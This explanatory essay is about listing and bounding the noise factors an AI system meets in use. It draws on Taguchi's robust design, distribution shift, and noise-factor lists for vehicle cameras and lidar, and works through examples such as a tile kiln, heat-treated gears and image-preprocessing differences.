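# Listing and bounding the conditions an AI system will meet in use, before release

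## Noise factors, distribution shift and what it means to bound them

A noise factor is a condition that changes how well a product works in use and that the designer cannot control, or cannot control cheaply. The term comes from quality engineering. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Concept of Noise in Robust Design* gives water in petrol and a power line near an AM radio as examples. A control factor is a design choice that the team can set, such as a material, a component or a training method. In robust design, an approach that Genichi Taguchi championed, engineers look for control factor settings that keep the product working while the noise factors vary, so they first need a list of the noise factors. Experience supplies most of that list for a tap or a brake pad. But an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to cope with whatever text and photographs people give it and whatever situations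 they steer it into, and it is an open question whether a team can write a useful list for one before release.

To take a simple example, a cake mix manufacturer chooses how much flour, shortening and egg the recipe calls for but can't control the customer's oven temperature or baking time. *Robust Designs*, a set of slides from NIST, the US standards institute, gives scores for eight recipes, each baked under four conditions: a lower and a higher temperature, each for a shorter and a longer time. The recipe with the larger amount of all three ingredients scores between 5.2 and 6.0. With less shortening and everything else the same, the scores range from 4.1 to 6.3. A recipe with the larger amount of flour but less shortening and egg scores 6.5 in the hot oven with the long bake, the highest of the 32 scores, but only 2.2 in the cool oven with the short bake. The slides do not label the scale,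 but if higher is better, a manufacturer who tests only long bakes in a hot oven will wrongly choose this recipe over the first, which scores at least 5.2 under all four conditions.

A single ingredient can involve both control and noise factors. *Robust Design*, a lecture from MIT's Sloan School of Management, uses the example of a brownie mix and classifies the number of eggs as a control factor and their size as a noise factor.

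### The P-diagram and its five groups

Teams often draw up the list on a parameter diagram, or P-diagram, a one-page chart with the system in the middle. On the engineering site Accendo Reliability, Carl Carlson names five elements around it: input signals, the ideal response (what the system is meant to produce), error states (unwanted outputs such as heat, leakage or an odd noise), control factors and noise factors. He treats the diagram as optional preparation for an FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), in which a team lists how each part or step can fail and with what effect, and ranks the results. For an AI component that finds pedestrians, the input signal is a camera image, the ideal response is the correct position of each pedestrian, and a missed pedestrian is an error state.

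The P-diagram groups noise factors under five headings: differences between units, deterioration, customer usage, the environment and neighbouring systems. MIT OpenCourseWare uses three, in effect combining the last three as external noise. In *Using a Parameter Diagram as a DoE Planning Tool*, a paper on the design of experiments (DoE), Barsalou, Wilcynska and Saraiva (2023) recommend keeping all five on the planning sheet as a checklist, even where some turn out not to matter, so that the team at least considers each. They are probably right to claim no more than that, because the headings help people remember factors but cannot supply one that nobody on the team has thought of.

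Piece-to-piece variation is the difference between one copy of a product and the next. In an AI system, it affects the hardware. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the five groups to car cameras and lists lenses misaligned with the sensor as an example. A chatbot's model file can be copied exactly, but the chips that run it can differ. Anthropic serves its Claude models on several kinds of chip, and its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded their responses. According to InfoQ (2025), the symptoms differed between platforms, and in the worst hour a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The parallel is loose, because these were faults rather than ordinary manufacturing variation. But a team that tested on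 only one kind of chip could easily have missed the two bugs that arose on Google's TPU chips.

Customer usage covers everything people do with a product, including what the manual advises against. PTC's *Noise Factors*, a guide from a software vendor, mentions skipped servicing, unauthorised accessories and use for a different function. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a comparable AI example, in which a cleaning robot and a delivery robot in the same hospital get different data because they do different jobs.

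The external environment is the easiest group to fill, with rain, fog, dust, cold and darkness. System interaction covers the effects of neighbouring components. Shahbeigi and colleagues include a curved windscreen here because it distorts the image before the camera captures it. A software example from Hodge and colleagues also fits, in which one module calculates the air temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit.

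### Wear in software

The remaining group is change over time. A tap's rubber washers harden until it leaks, but a program given the same input on the same machine will normally do in ten years what it does today. Wear in an AI system therefore happens around the model, in at least three places.

As sensors age, their mountings loosen, vibration increases and the images blur. Data also change because people change. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) cites research on software that detects students who game an online tutor instead of learning from it. In that research, contemporary detectors had more trouble with newer data than older methods based on decision trees did, so a more advanced model does not always hold up better over time.

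The third place is upstream, in the systems that feed the model. Cloudflare (2025), which carries web traffic for other companies, described such a case. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request came from a bot. The model depends on a file of features, meaning traits of a request, which a database query rebuilds every five minutes. On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the permissions on the database but left the model unchanged. Because the query did not specify which database to use, it began to return duplicate rows. The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. Newer servers crashed and returned error pages. Older ones kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors. The main disruption lasted about three hours.

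### When the data shift

Machine-learning researchers describe much of this in the language of probability. Write x for an input, such as a photograph, and y for the right answer, such as "pedestrian". How often each pair turns up is the joint distribution, and it splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a team used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. The change can be in P(x), which is how often each input occurs, or in P(y | x), which is the probability that y is the right answer for a given input x.

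If P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not, researchers call it covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues give the case of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian; the pictures are darker. If P(y | x) changes, they call it concept shift or concept drift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) has a gentle example: the same articles can reach two newspapers, but which of them count as local news depends on where the newspaper is. (A further term, label shift, covers a change in how common each answer is, as when flu spreads but its symptoms stay the same. It usually alters both parts at once.)

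Researchers have not given the two kinds of shift equal attention. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that much existing work assumes a fixed P(y | x). But a change in the right answer for a given input is arguably the worse problem, because P(y | x) is what a model tries to estimate, and because a monitor that only compares incoming data with test data can't detect the change if the inputs look the same.

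The split is also less clear than the formula suggests. Showing that the right answer for x has changed requires the same x in both sets of data, but many inputs in use are new. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore pairs old inputs with new ones and compares the right answers within each pair. It uses optimal transport, a method that matches two distributions so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. This gives a single value even when the two sets of inputs do not coincide, but the value depends on the pairing, so somebody still has to choose which old cases a truly new input resembles.

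Noise factors cause distribution shift in the data. Most of those on a P-diagram, such as rain, scratches and loose mountings, alter the image and so change the distribution of inputs, P(x). Concept shift, where the right answer for a given input changes, fits the diagram badly because the ideal response is assumed to stay the same while noise disturbs the system.

### Listing, bounding and the remainder

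Listing the conditions means naming the noise factors, and bounding them means setting a range for each. NIST's slides include a test of whether a car's ignition coil withstands salt water from the road. The noise factors are the type of salt, its concentration, water temperature, water pressure and exposure time. Engineers test each factor at two values, called levels. For example, concentration is 10% or 20%, temperature is 5 °C or 15 °C, and exposure time is one hour or five. If those levels serve as bounds, six hours of exposure is outside them.

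Teams can do the same for some of the conditions an AI system meets. Hodge and colleagues mention levels of rain and maximum wind speed. For an automated vehicle, these belong to its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. Other factors have no convenient unit. Shahbeigi and colleagues grade lens scratches as normal, low or high, where "low" means the scratch is tolerable for the AI and "high" means it impairs detection. These levels describe the scratch's effect on the system rather than the scratch itself, so an inspector cannot tell whether a scratch is low or high without running the model.

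Suppose a team has managed both steps. The listed region is then all combinations of the listed noise factors within their stated bounds, with every unlisted condition as it was in testing. The remainder is the share of real use that falls outside. Every failure happens in one place or the other, so:

P(failure) = P(failure | inside) × P(inside) + P(failure | outside) × P(outside)

No probability exceeds 1. Putting 1 in place of P(inside) and of P(failure | outside) can therefore only raise the total, which leaves a simple upper limit:

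P(failure) ≤ P(failure | inside) + P(outside)

Suppose the system fails once in 10,000 uses (0.01%) inside the region, and 1% of use falls outside it. The overall failure rate is then at most 1.01%, and use outside the region accounts for 99% of that limit. In a million uses, 990,000 fall inside the region and produce about 99 failures, while the other 10,000 could produce anywhere from none to 10,000. Making the system ten times more reliable inside the region lowers the limit only to 1.001%, while halving the share of use that falls outside lowers it to 0.51%.

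This estimate may be too pessimistic, because it treats every use outside the region as a failure, and many systems cope quite well with conditions that nobody listed. If this one failed only once in a hundred uses there, the true rate would be about 0.02%. But tests inside the region can't show how often the system fails outside it, or that 1% of uses fall outside. To estimate that share, a team needs records of real use, and before release it has at best the records of similar products. Even the figure of one in 10,000 holds only if the tests mixed conditions in the proportions that customers meet. A team that tested mostly in dry weather but sells mostly in wet places has not measured the failure rate its customers will see.

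There are five ways in which a list can fail, and they damage different parts of the sum.

1. A missing factor is a condition that nobody put on the list, and it adds to the remainder. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that their list omits reflections that produce ghost images of objects.
2. A level beyond its bound is a listed condition at a value outside its range, which also adds to the remainder. Cloudflare's file is an example: the engineers had set a limit, with a generous margin, and the file exceeded it.
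3. An untested combination brings together conditions that the team tried only apart. It lies inside the listed region, so it undermines the failure rate measured there. The camera grids of Shahbeigi and colleagues combine factors only within each of the five groups, for 252 rows in total, and no row puts a scratched lens (usage) in poor light (environment). Crossing the five grids would take about 80 million rows. Physical tests run into the same wall much sooner: Barsalou and colleagues describe a manufacturer facing 512 runs at a cost of at least 2.56 million euros, in figures that the paper rescales to hide the company. The team settled on 27 runs, in a design that can confuse the effect of a combination with that of a single factor.
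4. A changed right answer makes old test results wrong for inputs that look familiar. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads that somebody imports to Britain. They class this as a change of inputs, which it is, but an empty two-lane road can look much the same in both countries and the correct lane is the other one.
5. Conditions that respond to the system change because of what it does. Cloudflare refreshes its feature file every few minutes because, as the company notes, bad actors change their tactics quickly. Shahbeigi and colleagues do list malicious attacks, but with only two states, absent and present, which leaves no room for an attacker who learns from each attempt. Here both the failure rate inside the region and the size of the remainder can move after release, however carefully the team measured them beforehand.

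## The tile kiln and the noise-factor experiment in manufacturing

In the 1950s the Ina Tile company in Japan bought a tunnel kiln from West Germany for $2 million. The kiln heated the stack of tiles unevenly, so tiles on the outside had a different average size from those on the inside and also varied more. About 30% were defective. *Recent Developments in Quality Control* (Mullins, 1991) retells the case, one of the best known in Taguchi's work. Evening out the heat would have cost an estimated $500,000. Taguchi suggested changing the clay recipe instead, so that the tiles would come out the right size despite the uneven heat.

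The company's engineers and chemists picked seven things they could change, mostly ingredients, and tested them in eight production-scale runs. Lime, the cheapest ingredient, mattered most. When the company raised it from 1% to 5%, defects fell to about 1%, even though the kiln was as uneven as before. The team also found that it could cut the most expensive ingredient, a mineral called agalmatolite, without producing more defects.

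All seven factors were control factors. The team hardly needed a list of noise factors, because it could infer the cause from the tiles, and every production-scale run would have included that cause, with tiles in both the hot and cool parts of the stack. *Reducing Variation in an Existing Process with Robust Parameter Design* (Asilahijani, Steiner and MacKay, 2009) calls this kind of trial a robustness experiment, in which the team changes the design and the noise comes from ordinary operation. It even covers conditions nobody has thought of, provided they vary during the trial. But each design needs many repeats, since with eight measurements per design the estimated spread is typically off by about a quarter. The process also has to be running already. A product not yet on sale has no ordinary use to sample, so its designers have to name the noise factors and reproduce them.

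### From a dozen noises to two

MIT OpenCourseWare describes a procedure for choosing noise factors. The team interviews customers, service staff, suppliers and assembly workers, and brainstorms a dozen or more factors. It then selects 11 and gives each two levels, one that raises average performance and one that lowers it.

Testing every combination of 11 two-level factors would take 2¹¹ = 2,048 runs. The MIT procedure takes 12, arranged in a table called the L12 orthogonal array. Each factor is set to each of its levels in six runs, and every pair of factors appears in all four possible combinations, three times each. To measure one factor's effect, the team compares the average result at one level with the average at the other. Each of the other ten factors is split evenly between its levels in both groups of runs, so their separate effects cancel.

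The team then keeps the few factors that affect the result most and compounds them, or combines them into two extreme conditions. One condition sets every factor at the level that raises the result, and the other sets every factor at the level that lowers it. Each candidate design then needs only two tests. For the cake mix, the two conditions might be a hot oven with a long bake and a cool oven with a short one. MIT OpenCourseWare warns about noises that mask each other. A hot oven and a short bake partly cancel out, for example, so pairing them would make the tests milder.

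### Crossing designs with noises

The main experiment uses two tables. The inner array lists combinations of control factor settings, and the outer array lists noise conditions. The team tests every row of the inner array under every row of the outer array.

Asilahijani and colleagues analyse an example from 1993, in which car axle gears distorted during heat treatment, measured as "dishing". The engineers' inner array had 16 combinations of five control factors, including the temperature of the oil that cools the gears. Their outer array had all eight combinations of three noise factors: which of two furnace tracks the gear took, whether its teeth started out undersized or oversized, and which way up it lay in the basket. Pairing every inner combination with every outer one took 16 × 8 = 128 gears.

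Each of the 16 designs therefore has eight results. Taguchi recommended reducing them to a single number, the signal-to-noise ratio. The lecture *Robust Design* gives this version:

S/N = 10 log₁₀(mean² / variance)

One gear design has a mean of 9.63 and a standard deviation of 5.12. The squared mean is 92.7 and the variance is 26.2, so the ratio is 3.54 and the S/N is 5.5 decibels. A second design has a mean of 20.25 and a standard deviation of 7.43, so its S/N is 8.7 decibels.

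A higher ratio is supposed to be better, and 8.7 is the highest of the 16. But that design has the most dishing on average, and its results vary more than those of the 5.5-decibel design, which vary least of all. It scores highest only because a large mean raises the ratio. Taguchi defined other ratios for other aims. The one for results that should be small is −10 log₁₀ of the average squared result, and it reverses the order, giving −20.6 decibels for the design that scored 5.5 and −26.6 for the one that scored 8.7. The choice of formula can therefore decide which design ranks higher, and statisticians have called these ratios arbitrary for reasons like this.

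The first formula is defensible for processes in which the spread grows in proportion to the mean and engineers can use a separate adjustment to bring the mean back to its target. Doubling every result then leaves the ratio unchanged, so the ratio measures only the variation that the adjustment can't fix. But engineers have to check that the process behaves this way, and the gears don't seem to.

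Taguchi's loss function avoids the problem. In *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues give the loss from an item as k(y − m)², where y is the measured value, m is the target and k converts the squared error into money. The average loss is then k times the sum of the variance and the squared distance of the mean from the target. Their example is a 5-ohm resistor with a tolerance of 0.1 ohm. If a resistor at the edge of the tolerance costs $0.30 in losses, k is 30. A batch with its mean on target and a standard deviation of 0.05 ohm then has an average loss of 7.5 cents per resistor, even though most of the batch passes inspection.

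### Why a design change can cancel a noise

Let y be the size of a tile, x the amount of lime and z the temperature where the tile sits. A simple equation in which lime can alter the effect of temperature is:

y = b0 + b1x + gz + dxz

Here g is the effect of temperature when x is zero, and d is how much each unit of x changes that effect. Grouping the terms in z gives:

y = b0 + b1x + (g + dx)z

All tiles made to one recipe have the same x, so only the last term differs between them, and the variance that the temperature causes is:

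Var(y) = (g + dx)² × Var(z)

Setting x = −g/d makes this zero. If g = 4, d = −2 and Var(z) = 1, the variance is 16 at x = 0, 4 at x = 1, zero at x = 2 and 4 again at x = 3. At x = 2, the temperature still varies as much as before, but the size of the tile no longer depends on it. If d is zero, changing the amount of lime cannot reduce the variance, which is why ReliaSoft's *Robust Parameter Design* makes an interaction between a control factor and a noise factor a precondition of the method.

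The cancelling value may also be out of reach. In the gear experiment, the only noise that mattered much was which way up the gear lay, and the only control factor that clearly altered its effect was the oil temperature. Extending the fitted line to the point where the effect disappears gives an oil temperature of about 74 °F, roughly room temperature. The lowest that the engineers tried was 300 °F, and Asilahijani and colleagues note that other constraints ruled out so large a change. Within the tested range, they predicted that the standard deviation would fall only from 5.1 to 4.9. (Their sum takes the standard deviation of the gear's orientation as 0.5. For a factor coded +1 and −1 in equal shares it is 1, and the same model then gives a fall from about 8.1 to 7.4. That is still small.)

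Compounding can fail because of the same algebra. At x = 3 the effect of z has changed from 4 to −2. Suppose a second noise has an effect of +2 at that setting. The two compound conditions raise or lower both noises together, so the effects cancel and the tests show no variation. In use the noises vary separately, and each changes the result. A team that found its extreme conditions with the old design should therefore check that they are still extreme for the new one.

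### A noise that nobody listed

Asilahijani and colleagues add a term to their equation for all the other noises and assume that its variance is the same for every value of x, which may be false. Suppose that moisture in the clay, w, which nobody listed, also adds (1 + 2x)w to tile size. Let w vary independently of z, also with a variance of 1.

| Amount of lime, x | Variance from temperature | Variance from moisture | Total |
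|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

A team that lists only temperature picks x = 2 and ends up with more variation than it started with. If the clay's moisture happens to stay constant during the trials, the team will measure no variation and think it has solved the problem. A team that lists both temperature and moisture picks x = 0.75.

These numbers are invented, and a change of recipe could just as well reduce the effect of moisture or leave it unchanged. But they show that a missing factor adds to the remainder, and that tuning a design to the list can also make it fail more often outside the list.

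A list can also be too long. The gear team chose its three noise factors by brainstorming, and two turned out to be unimportant. One was the starting size of the teeth, which required the engineers to measure and sort gears at considerable cost. Asilahijani and colleagues think a cheap observational study beforehand would easily have shown this. For an existing process, they recommend looking for the main causes before any experiment, but they accept that designers of a new product have little alternative to brainstorming.

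### Hidden interactions and the combined array

Statisticians have also objected to how Taguchi's tables save runs. In the kiln experiment, two levels each of lime content (A), lime fineness (B) and agalmatolite content (C) make eight combinations, one for each run. The other four factors had to fit into the same eight runs. The type of agalmatolite (D) got the pattern that comes from multiplying the signs of A and B:

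| Run | A | B | C | D = A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | + | − | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + |

In column A, + means more lime, and in column B it means finer lime. If fine lime works best in large amounts and coarse lime in small amounts, the good results will be in runs 1, 4, 5 and 8. Those are exactly the runs with D at +, so the team will wrongly attribute the lime's effect to the type of agalmatolite. Mullins calls the assumption of no interactions "a major one" and reports serious doubts about recommending these tables to people who don't know what they are assuming.

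Taguchi's supporters have several replies. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the L12 table spreads each interaction evenly over all the columns, which keeps the error from falling on a single factor but doesn't remove it. *Robust Design* argues that single factors usually dominate, and recommends a confirming trial of the chosen design because a disappointing result generally indicates an interaction. This is a better reply, and the new recipe in the kiln case did work in production, but a confirming trial only covers the conditions on the day it is run. Supporters also point out that crossing the inner and outer arrays captures the interactions between control and noise factors, which robustness depends on. This is true, but the crossed design requires 128 gears.

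Critics prefer a combined array, which puts control and noise factors into one table. They choose runs that let them distinguish each control-by-noise interaction from any other effect likely to matter, then fit an equation to the individual results. The gear experiment had eight single factors and 15 control-by-noise pairs. With the overall average, that makes 24 quantities to estimate, so the design needs at least 24 runs and probably somewhat more. Fitting the individual results also shows which noise factor is responsible, whereas a signal-to-noise ratio combines them all. Asilahijani and colleagues consider this probably the best way to analyse such data, and it seems right for the gears, where it identified the one noise factor that mattered.

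A team can save further runs by choosing each one based on the results so far. *Enhancing Experimental Efficiency in Materials Design* (2025) compared a Taguchi array with an adaptive method of this kind on a welding problem. In 15 test cases, the model built from the array's 25 trials explained 80% of the variation, and the adaptive model explained 89% after 20 trials. The factors were settings that a welder can choose, such as current and speed, so the comparison concerns the number of trials needed, not noise. It still weakens the case for a fixed array where results come back quickly. Maghsoodloo and colleagues observe that almost half of Taguchi's arrays were classical designs, and that his contribution here was to make them easy for engineers to use.

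### Tuning a model against a stated set of conditions

Machine-learning researchers use a similar arrangement. In *BONSAI*, Kudva and Paulson (2025) tuned a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The control factors were the learning rate (the size of each training update), the number of nodes in each hidden layer, and the strength of a penalty on large weights. The network trained on clean 8 × 8-pixel images with brightness from 0 to 16. To create the noise conditions, they added random values of up to 5 to two rows of pixels at a time. They listed eight pairs of rows, four in each of two simulated environments. They then looked for the settings with the highest average accuracy across the environments in the worst listed case.

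The method allows 100 evaluations and uses the results of earlier ones to choose the next. Over 30 repetitions, it found settings with better worst-case performance than the rival methods did, on this problem and on all the others tested. Methods that tuned the network without any noise stopped improving early, well short of those results. So listing the deployment conditions helps if those conditions are the ones that occur. But the list leaves out 20 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight rows, including rows 2 and 3. It also leaves out tilted digits and darker scans. The experiment tested the settings on the same eight cases used to choose them, so it doesn't show how they would perform on any others.

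A different approach is to optimise for the average instead of the worst case. *Targeted Variance Reduction* (Miller and Mak, 2024) does this for simulated car brake discs. The team first has to specify how often each noise value occurs, which is more demanding than listing bounds. For a factor such as humidity, Miller and Mak suggest using past weather records.

If the team can't settle the conditions in advance, it can try keeping the control factor adjustable. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) discusses a factory camera that inspects products. Adding noise to the training images usually makes a network more robust to noisy inputs but may make it less accurate on clean ones, and the right amount changes with the lighting and the age of the camera. Retraining for every change is slow and expensive. The paper instead proposes imitating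 networks trained at different noise levels so that the team can pick a level during use, though someone still has to notice that the lighting has changed.

### What the method needs

The method works best when a few noises cause most of the variation. Asilahijani and colleagues calculate that if one noise contributes as much to the standard deviation as all the others combined, removing it completely lowers the total by only about 30%. If it contributes half as much as the others combined, the reduction is about 10%. The method suited the kiln because one cause, uneven heat, accounted for so much of the variation.

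The engineers also need to know enough physics to choose the levels. If the levels are too close together, the trial misses much of the noise's effect, and if they are too far apart, the results don't carry over to ordinary production. MIT OpenCourseWare advises teams to trace how energy moves through the product and look for noises at each step, which is good advice for a kiln or an engine.

Trials also have to use few resources. The factory could not ship any of the 128 gears from its experiment, whereas a hundred evaluations of a small image classifier use only computing time. But it is often harder to predict whether a change in a noise factor will help or hurt an AI system's performance. Engineers can expect a pedestrian to be harder to detect in thicker fog, so they know which end of the scale to test. The wording of a customer's question to a chatbot has no such scale, so a team can't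 choose high and low levels to combine into two extreme conditions.

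## Noise-factor lists for the cameras and lidar of automated vehicles

Engineers can apply the manufacturing method most directly where an AI system depends on ordinary hardware. The cameras and lidar of an automated vehicle get dirty, scratched, hot and old like any other car part. A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. Each sweep produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of thousands of dots, in which software has to find cars and pedestrians. Nobody can calculate from the design drawings how much dirt or rain that software will tolerate.

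### Rain on a partly blocked lidar

Chan and two co-authors at the University of Warwick used a P-diagram to list 16 noise factors of a lidar in *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (2020). Two are differences between units (the laser and its mounting), four are forms of ageing, four come from usage, three from the environment and three from other systems, such as the lidars of other cars. They also note which outputs each factor disturbs. For instance, wear in the moving parts changes the direction of the beam, so the lidar puts an object in the wrong place.

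Chan then simulated two of the 16 noise factors, rain and a partly blocked lens, on a single recorded sweep. The sweep came from a 32-laser lidar on a car with seven other vehicles around it. To simulate the blocked lens, Chan deleted every point from lasers 13 to 17. To simulate rain falling at 7 mm per hour, Chan used a model that weakened the reflections and shifted the measured distances. A standard program then grouped the remaining points into objects.

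With the lasers blocked, the car in front and the three cars on the left lost many of their dots, but the program still found clusters where they stood. In the rain it also found clusters, though the cars on the left looked more like random clumps than smooth surfaces. With both noises, it found no cluster for the car in front and clusters for only two of the three cars on the left, neither of them shaped like a vehicle.

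Two noise factors can together cause a failure that neither causes alone, even if neither affects the other. Suppose a car normally returns 100 lidar points and the software needs 40 to recognise it. If dirt and rain each remove 40% of the points, either one alone leaves 60, and the software passes both tests. Together they leave 60% of 60, which is 36, and the software misses the car.

The evidence is thin, however. Chan chose the lasers and the rain rate to do the most damage to this one sweep, then judged the clusters by eye. The conclusion that the combination "completely impairs object detection" at 5 to 10 metres seems too strong, because two of the cars on the left still showed up as clusters. The maximum rain rate of 7 mm per hour is also questionable. Chan stopped there because the data behind the rain model went no further, but it often rains harder. The simulation also treats the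 two noises as independent, whereas real rain leaves drops on the lens and can wash mud off it.

A Warwick study of cameras reached a similar result. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Baris, 2022) lists 30 noise factors and simulates two, an obstruction on the lens and distortion from the windscreen. Object-detection neural networks did worse under each, and the drop under both together was not simply the sum of the separate drops. *A noise analysis of 4D RADAR* (Chan, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues) lists another 22 factors for a radar. A car with all three sensors would therefore have 68 factors, or somewhat fewer if the team counted shared ones such as weather only once. With two states each, 68 factors have about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations.

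### From 22 camera factors to 252 requirements

The York framework of Shahbeigi and colleagues is meant to turn such a list into safety requirements. It starts from the same 30 camera factors and has three stages.

In the first, experts decide which factors matter to the AI component. They keep a factor if it changes the brightness or position of pixels, and drop it if it only slows the camera or makes it lose images. They give each remaining factor two or three states, such as "normal, low, high", and note which factors tend to occur together. The resulting table has 22 factors.

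Leaving out lost images is risky. If a camera that takes 30 images a second loses ten in a row, it supplies none for a third of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres. The table also has no entry for rain, fog or snow in the air, although it includes extreme temperature and low light. A team would have to take these weather conditions from another source, such as the vehicle's operational design domain.

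In the second stage, the team builds a grid for each of the five groups, with one row for every combination of states it considers possible.

| Group | Factors | Rows in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between units | 5 | 72 |
| Change over time | 4 | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | 12 |
| System interaction | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 22 | 252 |

In the third stage, each row becomes a requirement. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the software must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under the conditions in that row.

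Usage is the only group in which the team removed any combinations. Its six factors give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations. The table links three pairs of these factors: a vehicle impact with a misplaced sensor, a change in the vehicle's dynamic settings with a misplaced sensor, and a scratched lens with an obstruction. Removing every row with an impact but no misplacement leaves exactly 108. The other two links seem to have removed nothing, because the second row of the grid has changed dynamic settings with a correctly placed sensor, and the third has a scratched lens with no obstruction. Treating all three links as strict rules would cut the grid to 70 rows, but it would be wrong because a lens can be scratched and unobstructed. Shahbeigi and colleagues write only that scratches and obstructions often occur together, which doesn't justify deleting the exceptions.

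The 252 rows are the sum of the five grids. To cover every combination of all 22 factors, a team has to multiply them:

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568

The table has one more link, between a vibrating mount (change over time) and a misplaced sensor (usage). No single grid can apply it because the two factors are in different groups. Treating it as a strict rule would reduce the total from 80.6 million combinations to about 67 million. Testing all 80.6 million at one per second would take about two and a half years, and each combination would need many images to give a meaningful failure rate.

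The grids need fewer tests almost entirely because they never combine factors from different groups, although such factors can easily interact. Shahbeigi and colleagues put obstructions under usage and windscreen distortion under system interaction, so no row of the grids contains both. Baris found that the two together have an effect that separate tests do not predict. The combinations a team tests can therefore depend on how a list groups the factors. Chan's lidar list puts obstructions under environment, with the weather, so grids built from it would include rain on a blocked lens.

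The gap is large. The 22 factors have 30 degraded states, counting "low" and "high" separately. Of the 427 possible pairs of degraded states from different factors, 355 (83%) combine factors from different groups. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the requirements together to span all the intended conditions, but they leave the choice of the most critical combinations to future work. Their work is a position paper that uses the consultation with experts as an illustration, and nobody has yet tested a model against the grids.

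### Testing pairs of factors

When there are too many combinations to test, software testers often use pairwise testing, choosing a small set of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. Each test sets all 22 factors, so it covers 231 pairs. The camera table has 1,288 pairs of values, and 36 tests can cover them if the team ignores the impossible ones, because a standard orthogonal array of that size contains every pair. Any such set needs at least nine tests, since two factors with three states each have nine combinations. Higher-order versions cover every group of three or four values. The table has 20,216 triples, which need at least 27 tests.

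This saves a lot of work if two particular values are enough to cause a failure, whatever the other factors are. In the example with the dots, two are enough when the software needs 40 dots to recognise a car. If it needs only 30, any two noises that each remove 40% leave 36 dots, and the software still finds the car. A third such noise leaves about 22, which is too few. A team that has tested every pair may never have tested those three together.

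Noise factors also differ from the settings that software testers usually vary, such as the language or the browser. Most of those settings are harmless, so a failed test generally points to one bad pair of settings. But in a balanced table for the camera, the average test has 12 of the 22 factors in a degraded state. A pedestrian detector would probably fail most of these tests, and the team would learn little about how it performs with the two or three faults a car is more likely to have at once.

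It would make more sense to start with a clean, correctly fitted camera and add faults. That takes one test with no fault, 30 with one and 427 with two, or 458 in total. Including three-fault combinations brings the total to 4,294, and four-fault combinations add another 24,409. Some combinations are impossible, so the real numbers are slightly lower. A team could run thousands of combinations in simulation, even with hundreds of images for each.

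But stopping at three may be too early, because a car on a winter night can easily have a cold camera, poor light, dirt on the lens and an ageing mount at the same time. To decide where to stop, the team needs records of how often faults coincide, but it has few before release. It also needs a realistic simulation of every fault, whereas Chan and Baris each built two.

Malicious attacks, which the table treats as either present or absent, don't fit this approach well. Testing combinations of two or three faults is reasonable if larger combinations are rare, but an attacker can wait until rain, darkness and a dirty lens coincide. Combining listed factors also can't cover ghost images, which the list omits. According to Shahbeigi and colleagues, the Warwick camera team developed the list through practical experience and expert consultation, and it covers regular kinds of degradation rather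 than corner cases like these.

### Software between the camera and the model

Before a neural network can use a photograph, other programs have to decode the compressed file, convert its colours and resize the image. *SysNoise* (2023) tests more than 20 models to measure what happens when these steps differ between the system that trained a model and the system that runs it. It was apparently the first systematic study of the problem.

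Seemingly trivial differences in image processing can make a classifier less accurate. Two programs can decode the same JPEG file to slightly different pixel values because one uses a faster calculation. To enlarge an image, one program copies the nearest pixel and another averages the four around it. Some chips also store the model's numbers with 8 bits each instead of 32. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, classified 76.4% of test images correctly in its original setup. Changing the decoder lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, and the worst resizing method lowered it by 1.7 points. The worst resizing method lowered the accuracy of a very small model designed for microcontrollers by 9.3 points.

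The study also measured the loss from all the differences together, which can be compared with the sum of the separate losses. The sums below use the worst option tested for each step. The three tasks use different scores, each out of 100.

| Model and task | Separate losses added up | Loss from all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny, classifying photographs | 3.92 | 4.93 |
| ResNet-50, classifying photographs | 4.06 | 3.95 |
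| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, finding objects | 10.56 | 10.67 |
| DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50, labelling every pixel | 7.15 | 4.51 |

Adding up the separate losses works well for the second and third rows, but it underestimates Swin-Tiny's loss by a fifth and overestimates DeepLabV3's by more than half. Even where the total is right, a factor's separate loss may differ from its loss in combination. Storing ResNet-50's numbers with 8 bits lowers its score by 0.06 points by itself, but by 1.09 points on top of the other differences. Combined noise can therefore do less damage than the sum, unlike in the lidar example, and a team can't allow for it by adding a fixed margin to the results of single-factor tests.

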